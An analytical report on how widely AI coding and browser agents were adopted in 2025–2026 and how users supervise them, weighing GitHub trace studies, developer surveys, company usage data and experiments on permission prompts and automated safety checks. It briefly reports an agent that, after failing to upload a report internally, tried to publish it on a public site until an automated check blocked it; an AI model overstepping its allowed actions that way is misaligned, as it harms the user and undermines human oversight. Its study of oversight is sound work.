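Both of those studies stop in April 2026. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives a rough idea of the autumn. It examined the 1,805 most recent public pull requests on GitHub in two short windows, the later on 31 October. It found signs of an agent in 21% of them, and Claude Code alone accounted for 19.4%. Ordinary bots that update dependencies accounted for another 8.4%.

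The 1,805 pull requests were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error for a sample of that size, about two percentage points either way, doesn't apply. Amplifying estimates that programmers open about 1.6 million pull requests with Claude Code's mark each week. If those are 19.4% of the total, GitHub receives roughly 8 million a week, and 1,805 amount to about two minutes of traffic. The mix of programmers at work and automated jobs running could be quite different a few hours later.

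Amplifying also gives a higher figure of 30.1% for all of October, but it covers only projects in 32 programming languages. The share ranged from 16.3% for Vue to 42.6% for Swift. The monthly figure is probably steadier, because the other depends on what happened to arrive in a couple of minutes.

Neither percentage can be compared directly with the figures from Robbes and colleagues. Their studies count each project once, while Amplifying's sample counts a project once for every pull request and includes projects with no stars and hardly any code. The figures of 26% in April and 21% in October therefore don't show that adoption fell.

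Amplifying's trend figures need more caution than its shares. In August, Amplifying (2026) counted 514,000 pull requests a week with Claude Code's mark, so the 1.6 million in late October would mean a threefold rise in ten weeks. Over the same period, commits with Claude Code's mark rose only from 2.5 million to 3 million a week. The November edition also lists a total of 4.2 million pull requests for Claude Code, but at the late-October rate it would pass that total in under three weeks. The totals may follow a narrower definition, and Amplifying calls its count of Claude Code's pull requests its softest figure because it relies on matching text.

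The commit counts are more believable, and unlike Anthropic's company-wide revenue, they can help show whether Claude Code itself slowed in the summer. Growth of about 20% in ten weeks is modest compared with early 2026. It fits the estimates of Claude Code's revenue, which also showed slow growth in July and August, although public commits don't include corporate customers' private code.

### One bug fix and the record it leaves

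Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in an open-source project. With the default settings, the agent adds a co-author line to its commit, and researchers find it easily. The same fix can also go into the project with no trace at all:

- The programmer switches off the co-author line, which takes one setting.
- The agent edits the files, but the programmer reads through the changes and commits them by hand.
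- The project's maintainer combines the commits into one when merging them, which can strip out the co-author line.

Programmers sometimes prevent or remove these marks. Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that tell the agent never to sign its commits, and an automated job that deletes the labels Codex adds. Their search patterns also miss some projects where agents clearly did the work, such as workers-oauth-provider, a library from the internet company Cloudflare that handles logins.

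A trace can also exaggerate what the agent did. If a maintainer combines nine human commits and one agent-assisted commit, the result may look like a single large agent-assisted change. When an agent such as Codex marks a pull request but not its commits, the researchers assign all the original author's commits in it to the agent, even if the programmer wrote half of them. A co-author line looks the same whether the programmer rewrote most of the agent's code or never opened the file.

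The marks that agents leave on their work change over time. According to Amplifying, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, signed almost no commits before February 2026 and then about a million a month through the spring. Cursor's makers had begun adding attribution to its commits, so a chart of signed commits would show a boom in use that may not have happened. In November 2025, one of the signals used to identify Codex disappeared, and Codex briefly seemed to be absent from GitHub.

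### What programmers report

Surveys can cover work on private code, where most commercial programming happens. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers conducted between May and July. Of these developers, 90% said they used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% said daily. These figures include both agents that run on the programmer's own machine and agents that run in the cloud.

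| Tool used at work | Earlier share of developers | May to July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year earlier) | 21% |
| Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |

In the United States, 47% of developers used Claude Code. Worldwide, 31% named it as the tool they used most, so it was the main tool for most of its users.

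JetBrains ran the survey in eight languages and set quotas for each region in proportion to its estimate of how many developers work there. It then weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. Familiarity matters because people who already use a company's software are more likely to answer its surveys. Weighting can't fully correct for enthusiasm about new tools. If programmers who like trying them are also more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about them, the results will overstate the use of agents within every region and programming language. JetBrains also has a commercial interest, since it sells its own agents and builds Claude and Codex into its editors.

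The January figures come from a different survey, AI Pulse, which JetBrains (2026) ran among more than 10,000 professional developers. Small changes between the two surveys could therefore reflect differences in who answered. The rise from 18% to 39% is too large to explain that way, and so is the rise for Codex, even allowing for rounding in a figure as small as 3%.

Codex use in the surveys rose from 3% to 16% in about five months, doubling roughly every two months. This also provides an outside check on OpenAI's count of Codex users, which doubled about every 46 days between February and June. The two rates needn't match exactly, because the survey covers only professional programmers and OpenAI counts anyone who uses the product, but they are close enough to make OpenAI's figures for that period more believable. The surveys also suggest that the number of professionals using Claude Code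 roughly doubled in the first half of the year. At the companies tracked by Weave, the number of Claude Code users tripled over about the same period.

The 90% figure is harder to interpret. *AI Coding Agent Adoption in 2026* (Vaughan, 2026), an April summary of research that includes AI Pulse, gives the same percentage for developers who regularly used at least one AI tool of any kind for coding, including chatbots and autocomplete. Either almost everyone who used AI for programming had moved on to agents by the summer, or some respondents called any coding assistant an agent. That confusion is easy because Copilot and Cursor each offer autocomplete and an agent under one name. AI Pulse is also JetBrains' own survey, so the matching figures aren't independent confirmation.

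In the summer survey, JetBrains asked programmers what share of the code they had produced for work in the last month came entirely from agents, what share they had written with some AI help, and what share they had written alone. The averages were about 47%, 38% and 27% (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). They add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges such as "21%–40%" and JetBrains used the midpoints. If the averages are scaled to add up to 100%, the agents' share is about 42%.

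Developers varied widely around these averages. About 22% said agents wrote more than 80% of their code. JetBrains classed another 23% as manual coders, who wrote around three-quarters of their code themselves and left about a tenth to agents. Many of these manual coders must be among the 90% of developers who use an agent every week. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers relied on agents for more than 80% of their code, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK.

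These answers depend on memory, and few programmers keep a tally of who wrote which line. An agent may also write a file that its user then half rewrites. JetBrains discarded answers whose three parts couldn't plausibly add up to 100%, which removes careless responses but doesn't make honest guesses more accurate.

### How 90% and 26% can both be true

Most of the gap between the surveys and the trace studies comes from what they count. JetBrains asked people about their jobs, where the employer often pays for the agent and the code is private. The trace studies looked at public projects, many of which volunteers maintain at their own expense. A programmer who uses Claude Code daily at a bank but maintains an open-source library by hand would count as a daily user in the survey, while the library would count as a project without an agent in the trace studies.

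Even if most programmers use agents at work, researchers may find traces of agents in far fewer public projects. Suppose every established project had one programmer and 90% of those programmers used agents at work. If half of that 90% also used an agent on their public project, and 60% of those left a visible trace, researchers would find agents in 27% of projects, almost exactly the April lower bound. The one-half and the 60% are invented for illustration, but both are plausible.

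Timing explains a smaller part of the gap. The April count came one to three months before the survey, and adoption was rising by about 3 points a month. At that rate, the April figure of 26% would reach perhaps 35% by July, still far below the survey's 90%.

Repository counts also distort comparisons between products, because some products' work is more visible than others'. In the survey, nearly twice as many developers used Claude Code as GitHub Copilot, but Amplifying's estimate of 1.6 million pull requests a week for Claude Code is more than 130 times its count of about 12,000 for the Copilot agent. Many of Copilot's customers are companies with private code, and people who use it inside an editor usually commit the results under their own names. Even if the Claude Code estimate were three times too high, the corrected figure would still be more than 40 times the Copilot count.

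The survey is the better source for the share of professional programmers who use agents, though 90% may be somewhat high if respondents interpreted "agent" loosely. The traces in repositories are better for estimating how widely agents are used to write software that other people depend on, and they give a minimum. A company that searched its own code for co-author lines to find out which employees run agents would undercount them for the same reasons. It would also miss any agent that reads files and runs commands without committing code.

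## Use by office workers, companies and consumers

Most of the evidence about how office workers and consumers use agents comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, which studied their own customers. Researchers can count some of programmers' use of agents on GitHub, but an agent that rewrites a budget or answers an email rarely leaves a public record. Use outside software grew very quickly in early 2026, but from almost nothing, and programmers were still the largest group of users.

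### Three groups of Codex users

Johnston and colleagues split OpenAI's users into three groups: individual users on a Free, Go, Plus or Pro plan, organisational users on a Business or Enterprise plan, and OpenAI's own staff. Their data run to 11 June 2026.

| | Individual | Organisational | OpenAI staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly 98% |
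| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used a skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reports that nearly 98% of OpenAI's staff use Codex, compared with roughly 40% in August 2025. Johnston and colleagues write only that almost all active staff use it each week.

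For the two outside groups, an "active user" in the first row is someone who used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days. The 17.3% is therefore a share of people who already use OpenAI's products at work. It leaves out colleagues who use neither product and companies that buy from other vendors, so the share of all office workers who use Codex must be much lower. The individual figure of half of one per cent still represents about 5 million people, because ChatGPT had about a billion monthly users in June.

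The last two rows cover only people who used Codex, over a single week.

The researchers also had reliable job titles for some organisations. The average engineer there generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the tokens engineers generated. Among legal staff the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. A few heavy users can produce such a gap. If nine lawyers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT, and a tenth generates 1,000 in ChatGPT and 9,000 in Codex, the average lawyer's Codex share is 9%, but Codex accounts for 47% of the department's tokens. A security team that surveyed a few of these lawyers at random could easily miss the only one using Codex.

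Inside OpenAI, the legal and recruiting departments barely used Codex in January. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. Johnston and colleagues describe training sessions, regular feedback and unlimited use, and they warn that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace, so The Next Web is wrong to complain that the paper ignores whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex. Its stronger criticism is that OpenAI measured its own product and no independent party has verified the numbers. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of the academics worked on the study as paid contractors.

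### What a 189-fold increase starts from

Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among individual users, 189-fold in organisations and 12-fold among OpenAI's staff, according to OpenAI's study summary *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

Multiples this large are possible only because the starting numbers were tiny. In August 2025, just above 0% of active organisational users used Codex, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*. If 1% of a group already uses a product, the number of users can't grow more than a hundredfold unless the group gains members. Codex use had the least room to grow among OpenAI's staff. If 98% of non-developers there use Codex now and the number of non-developers hasn't changed, a 12-fold rise means that about 8% used it at the start.

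OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many non-developers used Codex in August 2025. The Next Web reports that non-developers made up about 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users in June, or 1 million people. Dividing that by the growth multiples of 137 and 189 gives starting numbers of about 7,300 and 5,300. A more detailed breakdown in the study puts non-developers at roughly 38% of individual Codex users and 30% of organisational ones, and the higher share would raise the starting number to about 14,000. The estimate is also uncertain because the study's growth chart counts people active over 28 days, while OpenAI's summary calls them weekly users. The starting number was probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands.

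In these figures, "non-developer" refers to how someone uses Codex rather than to their job. An automated classifier labels each request as software development, other work or personal use, and each user gets whichever label appeared most often over the previous 30 days. An engineer who mostly asks Codex to draft memos therefore counts as a non-developer, and some of the growth could come from programmers who already used Codex and began giving it other work. The researchers compared the labels with the job titles of a small sample of employees, and more than 90% of engineers and more than 90% of salespeople were in the expected group. Those jobs are easy to classify, and an analyst who writes database queries all day would be a harder test.

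Students, teachers and academics were the largest non-developer group among individual Codex users, at 7%, followed by product and project managers at 4%. Household administration accounted for 0.7%. In organisations, product and project managers were the largest such group, at 7%. Software tasks still dominated every type of account, though these include much besides writing code, such as setting up computers, managing repositories and investigating faults.

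Growth from several thousand people to a million or more in ten months is fast, even from such a small base. The data end four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, the product it aimed most directly at office workers.

### Tasks estimated at more than eight hours

To find out whether people were handing over bigger jobs, Johnston and colleagues had gpt-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, estimate how many minutes of hands-on work each user request would take an experienced person without AI. The requests came from a random 0.1% of individual users, drawn from those who allow OpenAI to train on their data.

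In December 2025, 35.4% of the sampled users made at least one request that the model estimated would take an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. For tasks estimated at more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

Part of this rise may come from people using Codex more. The measure counts users who made at least one long request in a month, and people who make more requests have more chances to do so. If 1% of requests were always for eight-hour tasks, a person who sent two requests a month would have a 2% chance of sending at least one long one, and a person who sent 29 would have a 25% chance. Those figures almost exactly match the study's. Codex users' requests probably did get bigger, because the models improved a lot over those months, but the twelvefold rise doesn't show by how much.

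The estimates are also shaky. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that records how quickly people solve each problem. The correlation between the model's estimates and the average time of the five fastest solvers was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The model tended to overestimate these solvers' times, which is unsurprising given that they are among the fastest on the site. The test shows that the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, but it is little evidence that a task the model rates at eight hours would really take a day, particularly if the task is a market report. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact" in its summary.

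The study also counts requests whether or not Codex completed them, so a request for a complete accounting system counts as an eight-hour one even if the result is unusable.

### Several agents at once

In the week to 11 June, about two-thirds of individual and organisational Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working simultaneously, and most of the rest never had more than two. At OpenAI, 28.6% of Codex users ran five or more at once at some point that week. Agents counted as simultaneous only if they worked in separate conversations and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

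The top 1% of OpenAI staff had recently logged about 71 hours of agent time in an average day, equivalent to roughly three agents working around the clock. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Outside the company, the typical user still ran Codex only occasionally, though running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% in organisations and 50% among individuals over the period studied.

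Skills spread faster than parallel work. The share of weekly Codex users who had used a skill in the previous seven days rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. This total includes skills that come with Codex, such as one for generating images, so it is far higher than the share of people who installed instructions from a stranger. But most of the growth came from plugins and from custom skills, which OpenAI doesn't distribute. Some of those are harmless, such as a team's guidelines for charts. For security, the important distinction is between skills that a company wrote for itself and ones that its employees found online, but the study doesn't separate them.

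### Tokens and productivity

The median lawyer at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. Nobody has shown that the lawyers completed 13 times as much work. Agents generate tokens while planning, reading error messages and redoing failed work, and also when producing documents that users discard.

The Next Web points out that the paper has no data on whether the quality of work improved or whether jobs took less time overall. If checking an agent's output takes as long as writing the document used to, the company has saved no time. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, citing a finding by Demirer and co-authors that large gains on single tasks may only partly carry through to final output, because people at later stages of the work remain a bottleneck.

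Some employers also give staff a reason to use more tokens than their work requires. In April, Meta introduced a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranks teams by how many tokens they use, according to The Next Web. A team can raise its rank by giving an agent pointless work.

### Claude Code outside software jobs

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a different view of people who aren't programmers by trade. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a model infer each user's occupation from clues in the transcripts, such as file names and vocabulary, and told it not to treat coding itself as a clue. A lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts therefore counts as a lawyer, whereas OpenAI's classifier would probably have labelled them a developer.

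The model could identify an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and data jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts, design and media. Management, sales and law grew fastest among the other occupations.

Fixing broken code fell from 33% of Claude Code sessions to 19% over the seven months, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled, from about 10% to 20%. A growing share of sessions therefore had little to do with software. Operating software, which includes deploying programs and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. This category deserves security teams' attention because an agent that configures a live system can do more immediate harm than one that edits a draft.

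Anthropic had a model judge whether users achieved what they set out to do. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. By this standard, people in software jobs succeeded in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%. When partial successes were included and no hard evidence was required, the two groups' success rates in those sessions were nearly equal, at 89% and 88%.

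Many scientists and financial analysts write code although their job titles don't mention it, so Anthropic's study doesn't quite show that people with no coding experience now do nearly as well as professionals. Anthropic also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand rather than in coding, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without knowing any Python. Novices by this measure reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5% to 7%. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and whether the user had a software job, so they don't merely reflect novices choosing different tasks.

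I think the results are good evidence that people who know their own field can get working software out of an agent, but much weaker evidence that the software is safe. Suppose the owner of a small hotel has Claude Code build a booking page. If the page takes bookings and passes its tests, and the owner thanks the agent, the session counts as a success even if any visitor can download the guest list. A professional might have noticed that flaw. Such flaws usually come from decisions about how to do the work, and users made only 20% of those decisions in a typical session, compared with about 70% of the decisions about what to do.

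The study also excludes automated runs with no person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. It could not track what happened after a session ended, so how much of this code was used is unknown.

### Large companies

The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

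This figure isn't comparable with the 17.3% of organisational users on Codex, because a company could be scaling agents in its customer service department while most of its employees never use one. Conversely, a company that told McKinsey it had no such plans might employ hundreds of people who use agents on personal accounts. The figure also covers agents from any supplier, including those a company builds itself. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has some interest in the answer, though a less direct one than OpenAI's.

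An increase of 13 percentage points in a year is much slower than the growth in Codex users, partly because a share that starts at 27% can't quadruple. Large companies also tend to need budgets and approvals before they expand anything, while an employee can start using an agent in an afternoon.

### Who used Perplexity's browser agent

The best evidence on consumers comes from Comet, Perplexity's browser. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analyses hundreds of millions of requests made by millions of Comet users between 9 July and 22 October 2025. It counts a request as agent use only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a mailbox or calendar, which excludes plain web searches. Its breakdown by task covers all requests from a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent.

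| Purpose | Share of requests to the agent | Typical tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity | 36% | Editing documents, handling email, changing account settings |
| Learning and research | 21% | Help with course exercises, summarising research |
| Media and entertainment | 16% | Searching social media, finding videos |
| Shopping | 10% | Searching for and comparing products |
| Everything else | about 17% | Job hunting, travel |

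About 55% of requests were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. Help with course exercises was the most common task, at 9.4%. The research period included the start of the university year, and Perplexity had opened Comet to students worldwide in September, so students may account for a smaller share of use at other times.

People rarely used agents to buy things. Searching for products made up 6.4% of requests and summarising product information 5.2%, but buying was not among the ten most common tasks, so it accounted for less than 3.3%. Many people were evidently happy to let an agent research products but preferred to make the purchase themselves.

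The websites where the agent was used are more informative about security than the topics of the requests. About 12% of requests were in Google's document tools, 11% in email and 9% on LinkedIn. In email and on LinkedIn, much of the text the agent read came from outsiders.

The agent's users weren't typical of the public. Workers in digital technology made up 28% of them, and software engineers alone made up 14%. Students came next with 12%, then financial workers with 10%. People in hospitality and tourism were the most over-represented compared with Comet's users, at 3.4% of the agent's users and 2.5% of Comet's. Countries with higher incomes tended to have more agent users per million people, with a correlation of 0.85 on logarithmic scales. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents connect to, cautions that such findings may not hold worldwide because researchers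 have mostly studied American platforms and know little about Chinese ones.

Yang and colleagues found that people with access from the first day made nine times as many requests to the agent as those who got it in October, when Comet became free for everyone. The first group had up to 15 weeks of access and the October group had about three, so the gap per week could be less than twofold. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the usual enthusiasm of early adopters. Early users also had to pay $200 a month or get in from a waiting list, so they were presumably keener to begin with.

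The researchers excluded business accounts, private browsing and anyone who had refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training. The excluded people may well be more careful about privacy than average, and the share of work use across all Comet users is probably higher than 30%. The classifier's labels matched a set of 1,000 checked requests between 81% and 89% of the time, so differences of one or two percentage points between tasks mean little.

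The study is also more than a year old. It covers the first three and a half months of one product, and Perplexity replaced the agent with a more capable version soon afterwards.

### Atlas and dots

OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025 and set 9 August 2026 as its end date, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026). Atlas ran only on Macs, although OpenAI had promised versions for Windows and phones. James Sun of OpenAI explained that persuading people to change browsers was much harder than adding features to the browser they already used, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*.

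Atlas's failure shows that, despite the growth figures, even a heavily publicised agent from the best-known AI company can struggle to win over consumers. It doesn't show that people rejected browser agents, since OpenAI moved much of what Atlas did into products people already used. The ChatGPT desktop app gained a browser that works with password managers, and an extension added ChatGPT and Codex to Chrome, so people who would never have installed Atlas may now have a browser agent.

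The price of an always-on agent also fell quickly. When OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, an individual needed a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents on its $20 per month Plus* (2026) reported that on 19 November OpenAI began a trial with a small number of Plus subscribers and opened dots to everyone on its Business Standard plan. On 2 December it began extending dots to all Plus subscribers aged 18 or over. マイナビニュース's *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026) notes that the change also brought dots to individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

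The lowest price for access to a dot, OpenAI's personal agent, fell by 80% in about nine weeks. OpenAI also raised usage limits for a time and turned dots on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Mediasat. OpenAI told Engadget it had nothing specific to share about free accounts (Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. That is an upper limit on how many could have a dot through a paid plan, and probably far fewer have set one up. A dot is only useful once its owner has connected a mailbox, a calendar or another account, and many subscribers won't bother. Those who do will have an agent that keeps watching for changes after they close the conversation. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address, so that users can forward a supplier's quote or copy the dot into a discussion about meeting times. The address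 will also give other people a new way to send text to the agent.

### What share of the public uses agents

Company data can't show how common agent use is. Johnston and colleagues can count the people who use OpenAI's products, and Yang and colleagues can count those who installed Comet, but neither can count people who use other products or none. Adding the companies' totals could count some people more than once, since the same person may use Codex, Comet and OpenClaw.

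A survey would avoid both problems if it asked a random sample of adults whether an agent had acted for them in the past week and which accounts the agent could access.

*OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) cites a survey by its publisher, PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments. In the survey, 62% of American consumers said they expected to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years. These respondents were predicting their future behavior and may never have used an agent. They may have pictured anything from a better search box to a program with their card details. Karen Webster, who runs PYMNTS, interprets the answers as interest in faster browsing. She compares letting an agent choose and pay to handing a valet your whole key ring, including your house and office keys. The Comet data from a year earlier fit her interpretation, since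 people asked the agent to search for products far more often than to buy them.

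## How much users let agents do without checking

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see and start a quarter of their interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. The company concluded that prompts protect people poorly, and in August 2026 it began making an automated check the default. There is good evidence that people approve prompts without much thought, but it is less clear how much safer the automated check is, because most of the tests come from Anthropic and compare it with a typical user, not a careful one.

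### The choices a user has

| Setting | Who decides on each action | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each action | The user | Constant interruptions |
| Allow a class of actions | The user, once, in advance | The rule also covers later actions that the user didn't foresee |
| Sandbox | Nobody, while the agent stays inside it | Somebody has to set it up and adjust it for each new tool |
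| Automated check | A second AI model | It misses some dangerous actions and blocks some harmless ones |
| No checks | Nobody | Nothing stops a bad action |

People often combine these approaches. A programmer might approve most actions by hand but let the agent run the project's tests without asking. A sandbox removes far more prompts than a single rule does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. But sandboxes take work to maintain, because many useful tools need access to a network or to the rest of the computer.

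Claude Code has an automated check called auto mode, the counterpart of Cowork's Auto setting. A second model checks whether the user authorised what the agent is about to do. Auto mode is meant to stop actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own systems. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. More often, the agent finds a safer route itself after a block. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

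Cursor has a similar check in its code editor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in the mode that uses the check are interrupted at least once.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, draws on millions of interactions with Claude. New users of Claude Code ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approve, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users who had completed around ten sessions. A turn starts with a user's message and ends when the agent stops.

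The rise in auto-approval could mean that people become careless as they get used to the agent. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work as it happens, stepping in when something looks wrong.

The interruption rate is weaker support for this than it appears. Users can stop an agent at a permission prompt by refusing. With prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions should rise with auto-approval even if people watch no more closely. Anthropic's charts also plot each rate separately against experience, so they don't show whether the same people interrupt and auto-approve.

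Users could plausibly watch the agent throughout most turns, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. That is much less plausible for the longest 0.1% of turns, which lasted more than 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Among businesses that build their own agents on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

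Part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect Claude Code's default settings. At the time, it asked users to approve every action by default, so new users who wanted fewer prompts had to find the auto-approval setting first.

University researchers surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Most interruptions are probably meant to get the work right, which is worthwhile but doesn't replace a security check.

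Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated by being more careful in other ways, but found none. These developers approved actions without close review more often than those who gave agents less freedom, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

Active supervision and careless approval can coexist in the same group of users. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, while 21% said they approved them by default. Neither sample is representative, and Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of their submissions, mostly because people had finished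 suspiciously fast.

I think experienced users supervise agents differently, but there is little evidence that their approach catches the dangerous actions that approval prompts were meant to catch.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. The same people can therefore say no, but the two decisions aren't much alike, because rejecting a plan often just means asking for a better one, while rejecting a command holds up work the user wants done.

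Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, so the share of prompts that users reject has since fallen by more than half. Agents may have improved and proposed fewer bad actions. But many users have also written rules that let routine commands through without a prompt, so the remaining prompts should be riskier on average and rejected more often.

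Those rules are often very broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as permissive. If these are all percentages of the same group, as they seem to be, almost everyone who wrote such a rule let the agent run nearly any command. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

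Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. The 25% of sessions that started with checks off include any that ran inside a sandbox, where going without prompts is much less dangerous. That figure can't be compared with the February figures to measure a trend, because it covers all users together and because people who disliked prompts could by then choose auto mode instead.

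Of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. They were most careful about letting agents read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved this without close review, and 36% did so for access to the internet and connected tools.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who weren't (43%). This is probably because heavy users hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used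 agents.

Even users who read approval prompts can find them hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had auto-approve on, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. These counts don't measure how risky each setting is, because nobody knows how many sessions went well under it.

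### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Approval rates can't show how often people miss something dangerous, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run anything harmful.

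Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how the two overlapped, which allows a further calculation:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
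| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and the automated check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone would have stopped, and it would have meant repeatedly interrupting testers.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to people at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at stake. They may have approved strange commands out of laziness, or because they sensibly judged that nothing bad could happen. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers were also being paid to finish a coding task and didn't know that their approvals were being studied. However, they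 knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

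The contrast between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers suggests that how well people supervise depends a great deal on what the prompt looks like and what else they are doing. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Anthropic's testers had to spot a dangerous command in the middle of other work. Neither the artificial setting nor session length can fully explain the testers' poor results, because nothing real was at stake in Yan's simulation either, and the testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands even early on. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the bad actions differed in kind, and whether travel insurance is unwanted is partly a matter of taste.

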